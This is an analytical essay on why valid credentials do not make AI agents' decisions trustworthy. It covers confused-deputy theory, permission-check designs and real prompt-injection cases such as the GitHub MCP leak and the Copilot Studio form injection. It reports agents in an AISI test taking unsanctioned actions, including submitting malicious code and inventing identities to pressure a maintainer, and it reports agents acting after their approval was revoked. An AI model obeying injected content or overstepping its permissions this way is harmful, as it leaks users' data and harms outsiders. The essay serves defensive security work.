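# Authorisation and behavioural integrity in AI agents with legitimate access

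## Access, authorisation and behavioural integrity

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads information, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, such as a database query, an email client or a payment service. Organisations give agents credentials and limit what those credentials allow, but the limits do not ensure that an agent has a sound reason for each action it takes. An agent can hold valid credentials, stay within every limit and still act on a decision that an outsider steered, for example by emailing it a false claim.

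The problem is older than language models. Computer security researchers described versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were worried about compilers and military time-sharing systems.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop step by step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

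Each new prompt in Codex starts with an exact copy of the previous one. An email that the agent opened at step three is therefore still in the context at step thirty, when the model may be choosing an action of a quite different kind. (When the prompt gets too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter stand-in that represents what came before.)

Credentials enter the loop at the tool call. The model produces only the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness or the tool supplies the credential, often an access token, and the receiving system checks it before acting. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) sets out a scheme in which an identity provider establishes who the agent is and the token's scope fixes what the agent can reach. An ordinary check of this kind covers the credential and the requested action, but not the emails, web pages and reasoning that led the model to request the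 action.

A prompt can also describe permissions, and the description is easy to mistake for the permissions themselves. Codex puts a message in the prompt that describes its sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) and lists the folders the agent may write to. The sandbox enforces these limits, but only for Codex's own shell tool. Bolin points out that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states the general rule that role prompts and instructions may usefully influence what a model does but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary.

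### One payment, two runs

NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before giving it access to a system. Its glossary entry for *authorization* collects more than ten definitions from different standards. Some refer to the privileges that somebody grants, and others to the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. It is clearer to use "authorisation" for the grant and "permission check" for the test that a system runs on each request. Standards bodies are still working out how to apply either to agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* as open for comments.

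Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The company is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. It has authorised the agent to pay registered suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice and instructed it to pay only when the warehouse system confirms delivery. The permission check covers the supplier register and the $10,000 limit, but the delivery condition exists only in the prompt.

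| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse system returns | a record confirming delivery | no record |
| Supplier's email | plays no part | falsely states that delivery was confirmed |
| Call the agent issues | pay $9,400 on invoice 4471 | pay $9,400 on invoice 4471 |
| Permission check | passes | passes |

The payment service receives the same call in both runs. The check works correctly when it lets the payment through in run B, because the agent is authorised to make it and nobody stole a password or forged a token. The goods may have arrived, but the warehouse never confirmed delivery. The fault is that the agent accepted the supplier's word instead of that confirmation.

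An agent has behavioural integrity when its decisions follow from its principal's task and from information entitled to decide them. Run A has this property and run B lacks it. Whether information is entitled to decide something depends on the question. A supplier's invoice is entitled to establish how much the supplier is asking for, but not that the warehouse received anything. Steering is changing an agent's decision through information that was not entitled to decide it. That information is usually untrusted content, meaning text or data from a source without authority over the task.

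### Neighbouring terms

Behavioural integrity has no standard definition, and neither does "integrity" in computer security. The closest old usage is in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. It defines a subsystem as having integrity if one can trust it "to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior", whatever the merits of that code. It lists supplying false data as one way a subsystem can improperly change another's behaviour, which is a fair description of run B. But the study assumes that somebody has already verified that the program behaves properly, and then seeks access controls to isolate it from subversion. An invoice agent has to read what suppliers send, so access controls can only partly isolate it.

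Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues (1991), in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems*, gave up on a single definition of integrity and listed goals in what they believed to be increasing order of difficulty. The hardest was to prevent authorised users from making improper modifications. Their example is an employee who may transfer funds to specific company accounts but should not make fraudulent or arbitrary transfers. They thought absolute integrity in this sense was impossible and expected organisations to settle for reducing the risk. The invoice agent is in much the same position, except that in run B the supplier is the dishonest party.

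Mayfield and colleagues also wanted records to match the outside world, so that an inventory file reflects the stock on the shelves. This requirement is separate from behavioural integrity, which does not guarantee a correct outcome. If a warehouse clerk scans the wrong pallet and the agent pays on the resulting record, the payment is a mistake, but the agent based its decision on the information its principal told it to use.

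Recent work on agents has produced a few competing terms. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates identity from "behavioral correctness". In its example, a refund is within the agent's authorised limit, but a standard authorisation engine cannot determine whether it needs a manager's involvement or the customer's consent, or whether it falls in a blackout period. A company could write down and check most of these conditions as further rules, whereas the problem in run B is which source the agent relied on.

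*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the word "verified" because people in the field use it to mean both that an action follows the rules and that it does what the user wanted. It also cites an argument from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, that verifying an agent's behaviour against a semantic property is undecidable. Specific checks, such as comparing one payment with one warehouse record, still seem possible, because the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every possible program.

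The SC Media commentary uses the term "intent" instead, meaning whether the user asked for this action. It proposes that the software around the model sign a digest of the user's request and the declared operation, so that a tool can refuse a call that does not match. This would catch an agent tricked into resetting a customer's password when the user only wanted a document summarised. It would probably miss run B, since the company did ask for invoices to be paid and the agent is paying one. "Agent Goal Hijack", the security organisation OWASP's label for this class of attack, probably doesn't fit run B either, because the invoice agent's goal is the same in both runs.

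### Hardy's confused deputy

The supplier in run B has no access to the company's payment system, but it gets its money through an agent that has access. Norm Hardy named this kind of arrangement in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX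 and let it write over BILL, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler cannot reject files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject everything in SYSX either, because somebody with legitimate access might want to send output there. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the ban whenever a new file appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence, and to notice the change, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

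He thought the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, so the compiler could try to open BILL on the user's authority and the attempt would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other authority mechanisms besides file access, so the fix did not generalise.

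Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user who was not allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for BILL to pass on, so the attack could not start.

Capabilities solve the compiler's problem, but they would not help with run B. Hardy's user chose a target that the user had no right to touch, whereas the supplier chooses no new target, since the payee, the invoice and the amount are all within what the agent may pay. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved the general version of this for a small formal programming language. On their basic definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks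 if, for every memory location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no control over the final value or could have written it directly. Capabilities are enough when the attack depends on the attacker handing over the target, but not when the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

One of their counterexamples closely resembles the invoice case. A privileged program reads a true-or-false value from a location that the attacker can write to, then uses it to choose whether to write 41 or 42 to a protected location. The attacker controls which number is written without ever touching the protected location. Similarly, in run B the supplier's email sets the value of "delivery confirmed", and the agent acts on it with its own valid authority.

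Rajani and colleagues make an exception for influence that the deputy accepts on purpose, which they call endorsement. For example, the compiler's bill may properly depend on the program the user submits. An invoice agent needs the same exception because the supplier legitimately sets the amount on the invoice. A rule that kept suppliers' text from affecting payments in any way would stop the agent from paying anyone.

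### Why language models are "inherently confusable"

A better design could have protected Hardy's compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that better design may never be able to protect language models from prompt injection, which is steering a model through instructions placed in content it reads. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the system. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

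Security professionals tend to compare this with SQL injection, an attack named after the language that programs use to query databases. A careless program pastes what a visitor typed into a web form straight into a query, and the database runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the typed text separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. Attacks peaked around 2010 and, after a decade of breaches and better defaults, are now rare on websites.

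The cure works because a database engine processes commands and data differently, which a language model does not do. The model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and the company's instructions and the supplier's email are both parts of that sequence. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. In Codex's own prompts, for example, each item has a role, from system down to assistant, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. This weighting can make an attack less likely to work but cannot guarantee that it will fail.

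This is why he uses the phrase "inherently confusable deputy". He argues from how the models work, without an experiment or a proof, and concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The practical advice, which does not depend on certainty about this, is that developers should assume an attacker can use any tool the agent has, constrain the agent's actions with safeguards that are not themselves language models, and log enough to notice an attack while the attacker is still refining it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

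He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would make the invoice agent nearly useless, because the agent would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened an invoice.

Run B also falls partly outside the argument, because the supplier's email could contain a false statement and no instructions. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could correctly classify the statement as data and still rely on it.

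Quarkslab, a security company, disagrees and treats the confused deputy as an authorisation flaw, with injection as only one way to exploit it. To illustrate this, it built a toy medical assistant with a tool that fetched the records of whichever patient the model named. A line in the prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient blocked a direct request for another patient's records, but hidden instructions in a document still extracted them. The attack failed once the tool checked that the requested patient matched the logged-in user, even with the earlier, weaker prompt restored.

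That is good evidence for putting checks in tools, and David C, who prefers safeguards outside the model, would presumably agree. But the repair worked because the logged-in patient had no right to the other patient's records, so the tool could reject the request. The invoice agent is authorised to pay $9,400 on invoice 4471. Its payment tool could block the payment in run B only if someone moved the delivery condition from the prompt into the tool and had the tool query the warehouse system directly.

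## What a permission check decides

A permission check takes a description of a request and returns allow or deny. The description covers who is asking, which action they want, which resource it affects and any conditions the rules attach. For the invoice agent, these are the agent's identity, the action "pay", invoice 4471 with its registered supplier, and the $10,000 limit.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes how a checker called ScopeGate handles requests to use a payment tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool that no policy covers, including misspelled tool names that a model makes up. It then compares arguments such as the account and the payee with lists of allowed values. The amount must be a finite real number within range. Testing only whether the amount is above the limit would let the value "not a number" through, because every such comparison with it is false.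 Finally, the request needs an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so that a retry does not pay twice. If an error occurs at any step, ScopeGate denies the request.

Companies write the rules behind a permission check in several ways. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as accounts-payable clerk, and gives the agent that role. Attribute-based rules test properties of the request, so one rule can allow payments of up to $10,000 to registered suppliers on working days. A token scope is a label on the agent's access token, such as "create payments", and the receiving service checks that it matches the requested operation.

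Limits can be lost when permission passes from one of these forms to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but would also let the agent write to Bob. The invoice agent would have the same problem if its token covered payments in general and nothing else enforced the $10,000 limit.

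Agents also pass authority on to other agents. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), authority passes from the user to an orchestrating agent, then to a sub-agent and a tool. At each step, the surrounding software gives the new holder only the permissions that the previous holder had and the new holder's role allows. If the invoice agent hands some of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent cannot get a higher payment limit than the invoice agent has.

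The name of a setting can be a poor guide to what a check covers. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies who could bring about each one in three coding agents. In one of them, OpenCode, Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves it a shell that can edit files, so Plan mode and the normal Build mode allowed the same 537 outcomes. In Codex, full access added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible with approvals, but it raised the share that the assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

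### Why runs A and B get the same answer

Even if the check on the invoice agent had none of these gaps, it would have to allow both payments or deny both, because its decision depends only on its inputs, which are identical in runs A and B. Narrower roles and shorter-lived tokens change the rule, but no rule based only on these inputs can distinguish the two runs.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that when a permission check works perfectly, and every protected effect passes through a monitor that the agent cannot control, each of those effects falls within a ceiling that the user issued. The proof shows that the effect lies within the permissions that the action requires, which lie within those the agent currently holds, which lie within the ceiling. Both runs satisfy the theorem, but the paper states explicitly that the theorem does not show that an action serves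 the user's intent.

A check can distinguish the runs only if it has an input that differs between them. That input could be the warehouse system's answer or the information the agent relied on. Two recent designs give the check more information, and either could catch run B under the right conditions.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

An approval can lapse after an agent reads it but before the action happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software deployment and somebody then revokes the only approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check on their versions passes and the deployment goes ahead without permission.

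Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, puts the check at the last point where the service can still withhold the effect. The service must find a justification with these parts:

- a live grant that names this exact effect
- current premises, meaning outside facts that the approval depends on
- completed dependencies, such as an earlier step that had to finish
- a match between the request and the approved effect in target, operation and content
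- a path that nobody has cancelled or replaced.

Trusted services sign these claims. The agent can carry identifiers for them but cannot issue or alter them. The check and the write happen as one indivisible step, so a revocation cannot take effect between them.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then revokes the newer approval. A check that tested each part separately would pass, because the old approval is still live and the newer one names the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro gives a machine-checked proof that the combined requirement prevents this, provided issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier. So far this mix-up has appeared only in constructed cases.

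Other approval failures have happened in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories for three agent products, all with fixes. In five, an approval still applied after something had changed, such as a script being rewritten. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product executed something the approval never covered, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common these failures are.

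Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice that an approval had lapsed, using 18 tasks on local services. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In different runs, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for querying the current status. The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task without authority, on a service that did not repeat the permission check.

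| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Anthropic's API refused many of Fable's runs, so Fable's figures cover only the rest. The three strongest models almost always respected a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. The first column is a little unfair to the models, because in some runs they had no way to discover the change.

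With the check in the service, unauthorised completions necessarily fell to zero, because the scoring applied the same rule as the check. The added latency is a more informative result. Compared with a simpler authoriser that enforced the same policy, the monitor added less than a millisecond on average to a path of roughly 50 milliseconds.

Whether this design stops run B depends on what the company declares. If the company lists confirmed delivery as a premise and accepts confirmation only from the warehouse system, the supplier's email does not count and the payment fails. If the delivery condition is only in the prompt, the payment goes through, because the approval is live and nothing has changed. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly excludes facts that the policy omits.

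### Deriving permissions from the task

Turning conditions like this into policy is a lot of work for an agent with many kinds of task. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. In its system, Formal Authorization for Verified Agents, a language model reads the task and fills in a structured form with the intent, the assets involved, the actions, the obligations and the places where data may go. Each entry links to the text that supports it. Ordinary code converts the form into a graph of data sources, tool calls and destinations. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then tests whether granting the requested permission would break the policy. If it would, the solver returns the path through the graph that causes the violation.

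The graph can represent the order of events. "Commit only after the tests pass" becomes a constraint that grants permission to commit only if an earlier node records a successful test. Under the delivery condition, permission to pay invoice 4471 likewise requires an earlier node that records confirmed delivery. FAVA could therefore catch run B in principle, if the model extracted the condition and the policy did not let a supplier's email create that node. Rules about order seem common. Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public repositories and found such rules in 90% of the projects.

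FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It stopped 98.9% of the actions it should have stopped, but allowed only 57.7% of the benign ones. On OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, which supply 576 of the cases, it allowed only 3 of 72 benign ones. Blocking everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, where FAVA scored 90.8%, and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety, the same as FAVA. One of the comparison systems, a keyword filter, did block everything on OpenAgentSafety. FAVA's perfect scores came from two smaller sets, and in the larger of them the benchmark itself supplied the evidence of each violation.

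Zhang and colleagues deliberately designed FAVA to block any action whose risk remains sensitive or unclear, even when the solver finds no violation. That may be reasonable for an agent that can wipe a disk, but an invoice agent that refused nearly every legitimate payment would be useless.

The solver works well, with a median time of under a millisecond per check. Most of the errors came from the language model's extraction step. For instance, it flagged a user-supplied offensive quotation as newly written abuse, and it missed one project's testing requirements entirely. The formal guarantee applies only after the graph is built, so it does not cover these errors.

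What a permission check allows also depends on which text the system derives the permissions from. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes sessions in which a user gave the landlord's account number, the agent read a notice containing an attacker's account number, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies generated from a summary of the session allowed the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, because the summary recorded the two accounts side by side, while policies generated from the user's own words never allowed it.

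*ToolFence* (2026) guards against this by giving the model that writes the policy only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Its example payment permission requires the recipient and amount to match the request and allows only one call. This suits "pay my landlord $900" better than "pay this week's invoices", where the amounts must come from the suppliers. ToolFence can also accept a value from a specified field in a specified tool's result, which is closer to what the invoice agent needs.

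### Requests that pass one at a time

Several permitted requests can add up to something that the rules forbid. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from the research firm Forrester, gives three examples. A company caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers. A support agent with permission to read individual customer records retrieves 200 of them and compiles a database, which amounts to a bulk export that no user may perform. Five agents for different product lines contact the same customer on the same day. Each keeps to its own limit, but the company allows only one contact a day.

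A check can catch the split payment if it keeps a record of earlier requests. Forrester describes a product design that accepts only one payment per invoice ID, so the second transfer fails however the agent planned it. *AGATE* (2026) uses a ledger in which a grant can have a limit per call, a cumulative limit and a maximum number of uses. With a cumulative limit of $1,000, the first transfer would exhaust the grant. Forrester calls its examples unsolved, which seems too pessimistic here, since the same article describes a fix. However, a supplier who sends five small invoices would get past a limit per invoice, so the company would have to count by supplier or purchase order instead.

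The five agents need a shared record. In *Matoi* (2026), the rule for budgets is to evaluate a shared limit over the workers' joint history, not separately for each worker. Agents can still exceed the limit because of timing. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents working on a task that permits one item. If both check the remaining allowance before either spends it, they buy two. Checking and reserving the allowance in one indivisible step prevents this.

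A timeout makes purchases harder to count because the first one may or may not have gone through. The record has to list the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms. An idempotency key lets the seller recognise a repeated order, but if the agent responds to the timeout by splitting the order or switching tools, the key no longer matches.

Counting can also go wrong when somebody edits the permissions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) considers a task that may delete file A once and file B once. The system searches the permissions in order and uses up the first that fits, starting with the one for B. Suppose somebody widens that first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again, which the task doesn't allow.

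A count alone is a crude way to catch the 200-record export, since a support agent may have good reasons to read 200 records over a few weeks. The export is a problem because all the records ended up in one database. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track this with lineage, where each new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions injected into a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the file's lineage includes the raw rows.

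The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the rate of unsafe effects for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while slightly impairing legitimate work. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who got an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. A full event log with the user's original instructions reduced this to 32.5%, and a display that connected the pending action to its history reduced it to 24.2%, though the difference between the log and the display could be due to chance.

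A coarser method tracks the session instead of each file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can change the outside world. Once a session has accessed sensitive data, that access still counts after the agent gives it up. The invoice agent probably needs all three, so its developers would have to divide the work between separate sessions.

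None of these records would expose run B. One agent makes one payment, for the full amount, to the right supplier.

### Bad permissions or a steered decision

When an agent with valid access causes harm, the cause may be a steered decision or a mistake in the permissions. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the principal would ever accept the same action for a good reason. If not, the permission check should have refused it. In the invoice example, the company would pay $9,400 on invoice 4471 after a confirmed delivery, so the fault in run B lies in the agent's decision.

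Meta's account-support assistant is a case of a missing check. It can send a password reset link to people who have lost access to their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from properly verifying that the email address matched the account. Attackers could therefore receive reset links for other people's accounts, and could log in if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

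The breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's report on Meta's filing in Maine. The Decoder puts the total at up to 20,225 accounts. The true number may be lower, since Meta said its count of 37 for Nebraska was an upper bound that could include legitimate owners.

Gizmodo describes this as hackers tricking a chatbot, and Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* compares it to Hardy's compiler. The comparison is fair, but a permission check could have blocked the request without judging the conversation, because nothing a stranger tells the assistant could justify sending them someone else's reset link. Stack Overflow suggests requiring a session authenticated as the account's owner, which is awkward for an owner who is locked out. Meta's plan to compare the address with the account's existing information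 suits password resets better.

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the agents' permissions were too broad. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

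AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI would not have accepted an agent deceiving a real maintainer for any reason, so by the test above the permissions were missing a limit. AISI is now adding finer network controls.

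Nobody outside appears to have steered the agents into this. AISI's explanation is that they persistently pursued their task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible without going out of scope. In one partial exception, an agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, acting on content that had no authority over their task. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI has since reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

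### Moving the condition into the check

If the company moves the delivery condition into the payment service, run A's payment goes through and run B's fails, whatever the supplier wrote and however the agent reasoned. This works only if the service fetches the warehouse record itself. If the agent fills in a "delivery confirmed" field instead, the supplier's email can still determine the value by influencing what the agent enters.

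The same approach works for any condition that someone can state in advance and a program can test against reliable data. Stack Overflow recommends asking what the person who used to do the job checked, then writing those checks as code. *MasDrift* (2026) includes a vendor payment policy that lets the agent retrieve purchase orders and receiving records, run an anomaly check and prepare a batch of payments, but issue the payments only after the user explicitly approves the batch.

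This argument is largely right for routine payments. A company that can state its condition should put it in the check before trying anything more elaborate.

Conditions like this are easy to state, but only after somebody has found the case that the existing rules miss. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may send the public parts of a private report to Alice. A rule that allows only public text would still let the agent send public text unrelated to the report. They therefore require the text to come from the function that strips out private fields, but an attacker's document can go through that function too. A further rule about where the function's input comes from closes this gap without blocking legitimate deliveries.

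A permission check can handle some decisions that sound like judgement calls. In another of Forrester's examples, a user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud host and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more because it deploys faster. If the company already has a list of compliant hosts and their prices, a short program can catch this. If compiling the list was part of the agent's job, the program has no independent list to check the recommendation against.

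It is harder to check that the agent chose the best supplier. A check can require that the supplier is on the register, charges less than a set price and passed its last quality audit. Several suppliers may meet these conditions, and the check has to allow any of them, so it cannot stop a misleading email from changing which one the agent picks. The company could replace the choice with a formula that weighs price, speed and reliability, but then it would not need the agent to choose. Companies also tend to want judgement when they cannot write a satisfactory formula.

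Requiring a manager's approval is not enough either, because the manager may be relying on incomplete information from the agent. Forrester describes an agent that recommends a vendor for its low unit cost, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but leaves out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves. A permission check can confirm that approval, and a standard form could include litigation and audit results for every vendor, but the form would still miss any relevant fact that nobody thought to include.

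## How an authorised agent's reasoning is steered

In run B, a false statement in a supplier's email changed what the invoice agent believed about a delivery. Outsiders can also change an agent's goal, how it chooses among permitted options, and the values it puts into a call. The table shows how a supplier might do each of these to the invoice agent, assuming the company also lets the agent read contracts and write to suppliers.

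| What changes | What reaches the agent | What the agent does next | Why the check allows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A note inside an invoice requests copies of rival suppliers' contracts | Finds the contracts and emails them to the supplier | The agent may read contracts and write to suppliers |
| Facts believed | An email falsely states that the warehouse confirmed delivery | Pays the invoice | The supplier is registered and the amount is under $10,000 |
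| Criteria | Three invoices are due, there is cash for one, and a supplier calls its own the most urgent | Pays that one instead of the oldest | The agent may pay any of the three |
| Values in the call | An email gives the total as $9,400, although the agreed price is $8,400 | Pays the right invoice, but $1,000 too much | The amount is still under $10,000 |

The company is most likely to notice the emailed contracts, because it never asked for anything like that. If a fact, criterion or value is changed instead, the agent still pays invoices as instructed, and only its reasons or the details are wrong.

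The content that causes the change also varies. It may contain an instruction to the model, like the note requesting contracts, or only a statement, like the email in run B. The order of a list can influence a choice even if the list contains neither. Software that scans incoming text for commands might catch the request for contracts, but it cannot catch the email in run B, because an honest supplier whose goods had arrived would write the same sentence.

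### A new goal

The security company Invariant Labs staged an attack of this kind on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the company's researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. The account held a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal material.

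Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by posting an "issue". The researchers played the attacker and posted one. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they asked in it for more information about the game's author and a list of the author's other repositories, including private ones, and claimed that the author was not concerned about privacy. They then played the owner and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, fetched the issues and read the private repositories to find the requested information. It put the results in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

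The agent had permission to read the private repositories and to open pull requests on the public one, so a check on either request alone would find nothing wrong. The attack also didn't depend on a bug in GitHub's MCP server. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The session rule described earlier forbids much the same combination.

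Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking actions carefully before approving them, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". Invariant Labs, which develops software for enforcing rules on agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That limit would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop a developer from asking the agent to copy a fix from a private repository to a public one. An attacker could still steer what the agent does within the public repository.

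Capsule Security, another security company, found a similar route into business data through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. Agents built with it can read form submissions on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents and lists. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that an attacker could use such a form to override the agent's intended behaviour. The attacker typed text resembling a system message, the part of a prompt that normally carries the developer's instructions, into a public comment field. The agent then used its connected actions to email customer data out of the company, according to CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026).

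The person filling in the form needed no account and had no right to see customer data, but the permission check covered only the agent, which did have that right. This makes the agent another confused deputy. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that Capsule found the same kind of weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, and that Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

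The Copilot Studio flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the entry to 22 January 2026, and Capsule's findings came out in mid-April. According to SC Media, Capsule called it highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform to get an entry.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record, classifies the flaw as command injection, meaning that a program failed to neutralise special elements in text before using it in a command. The label fits awkwardly because, although developers can strip out text that imitates a system message, the GitHub issue read like an ordinary feature request and contained no special elements to neutralise. SC Media's commentator thinks Microsoft's patch closed one path for stealing data without fixing the underlying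 problem. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an earlier leak from the same product, where the fix seemed mainly to filter the known prompt.

Security researchers demonstrated both the GitHub and Copilot Studio attacks, using repositories they had set up themselves for the GitHub one. These demonstrations are good evidence that an outsider can use an agent's valid access for their own goal, but they don't show how often criminals succeed in doing so.

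### False facts

An agent that ignored every instruction from outsiders would have resisted the GitHub and Copilot Studio attacks, but not the false statement in run B. It also cannot disbelieve everything it reads, because the warehouse record is also text that a tool returns.

The two kinds of content can also appear together. The false claim that the game's author was not concerned about privacy gave the model a reason to follow the instruction next to it.

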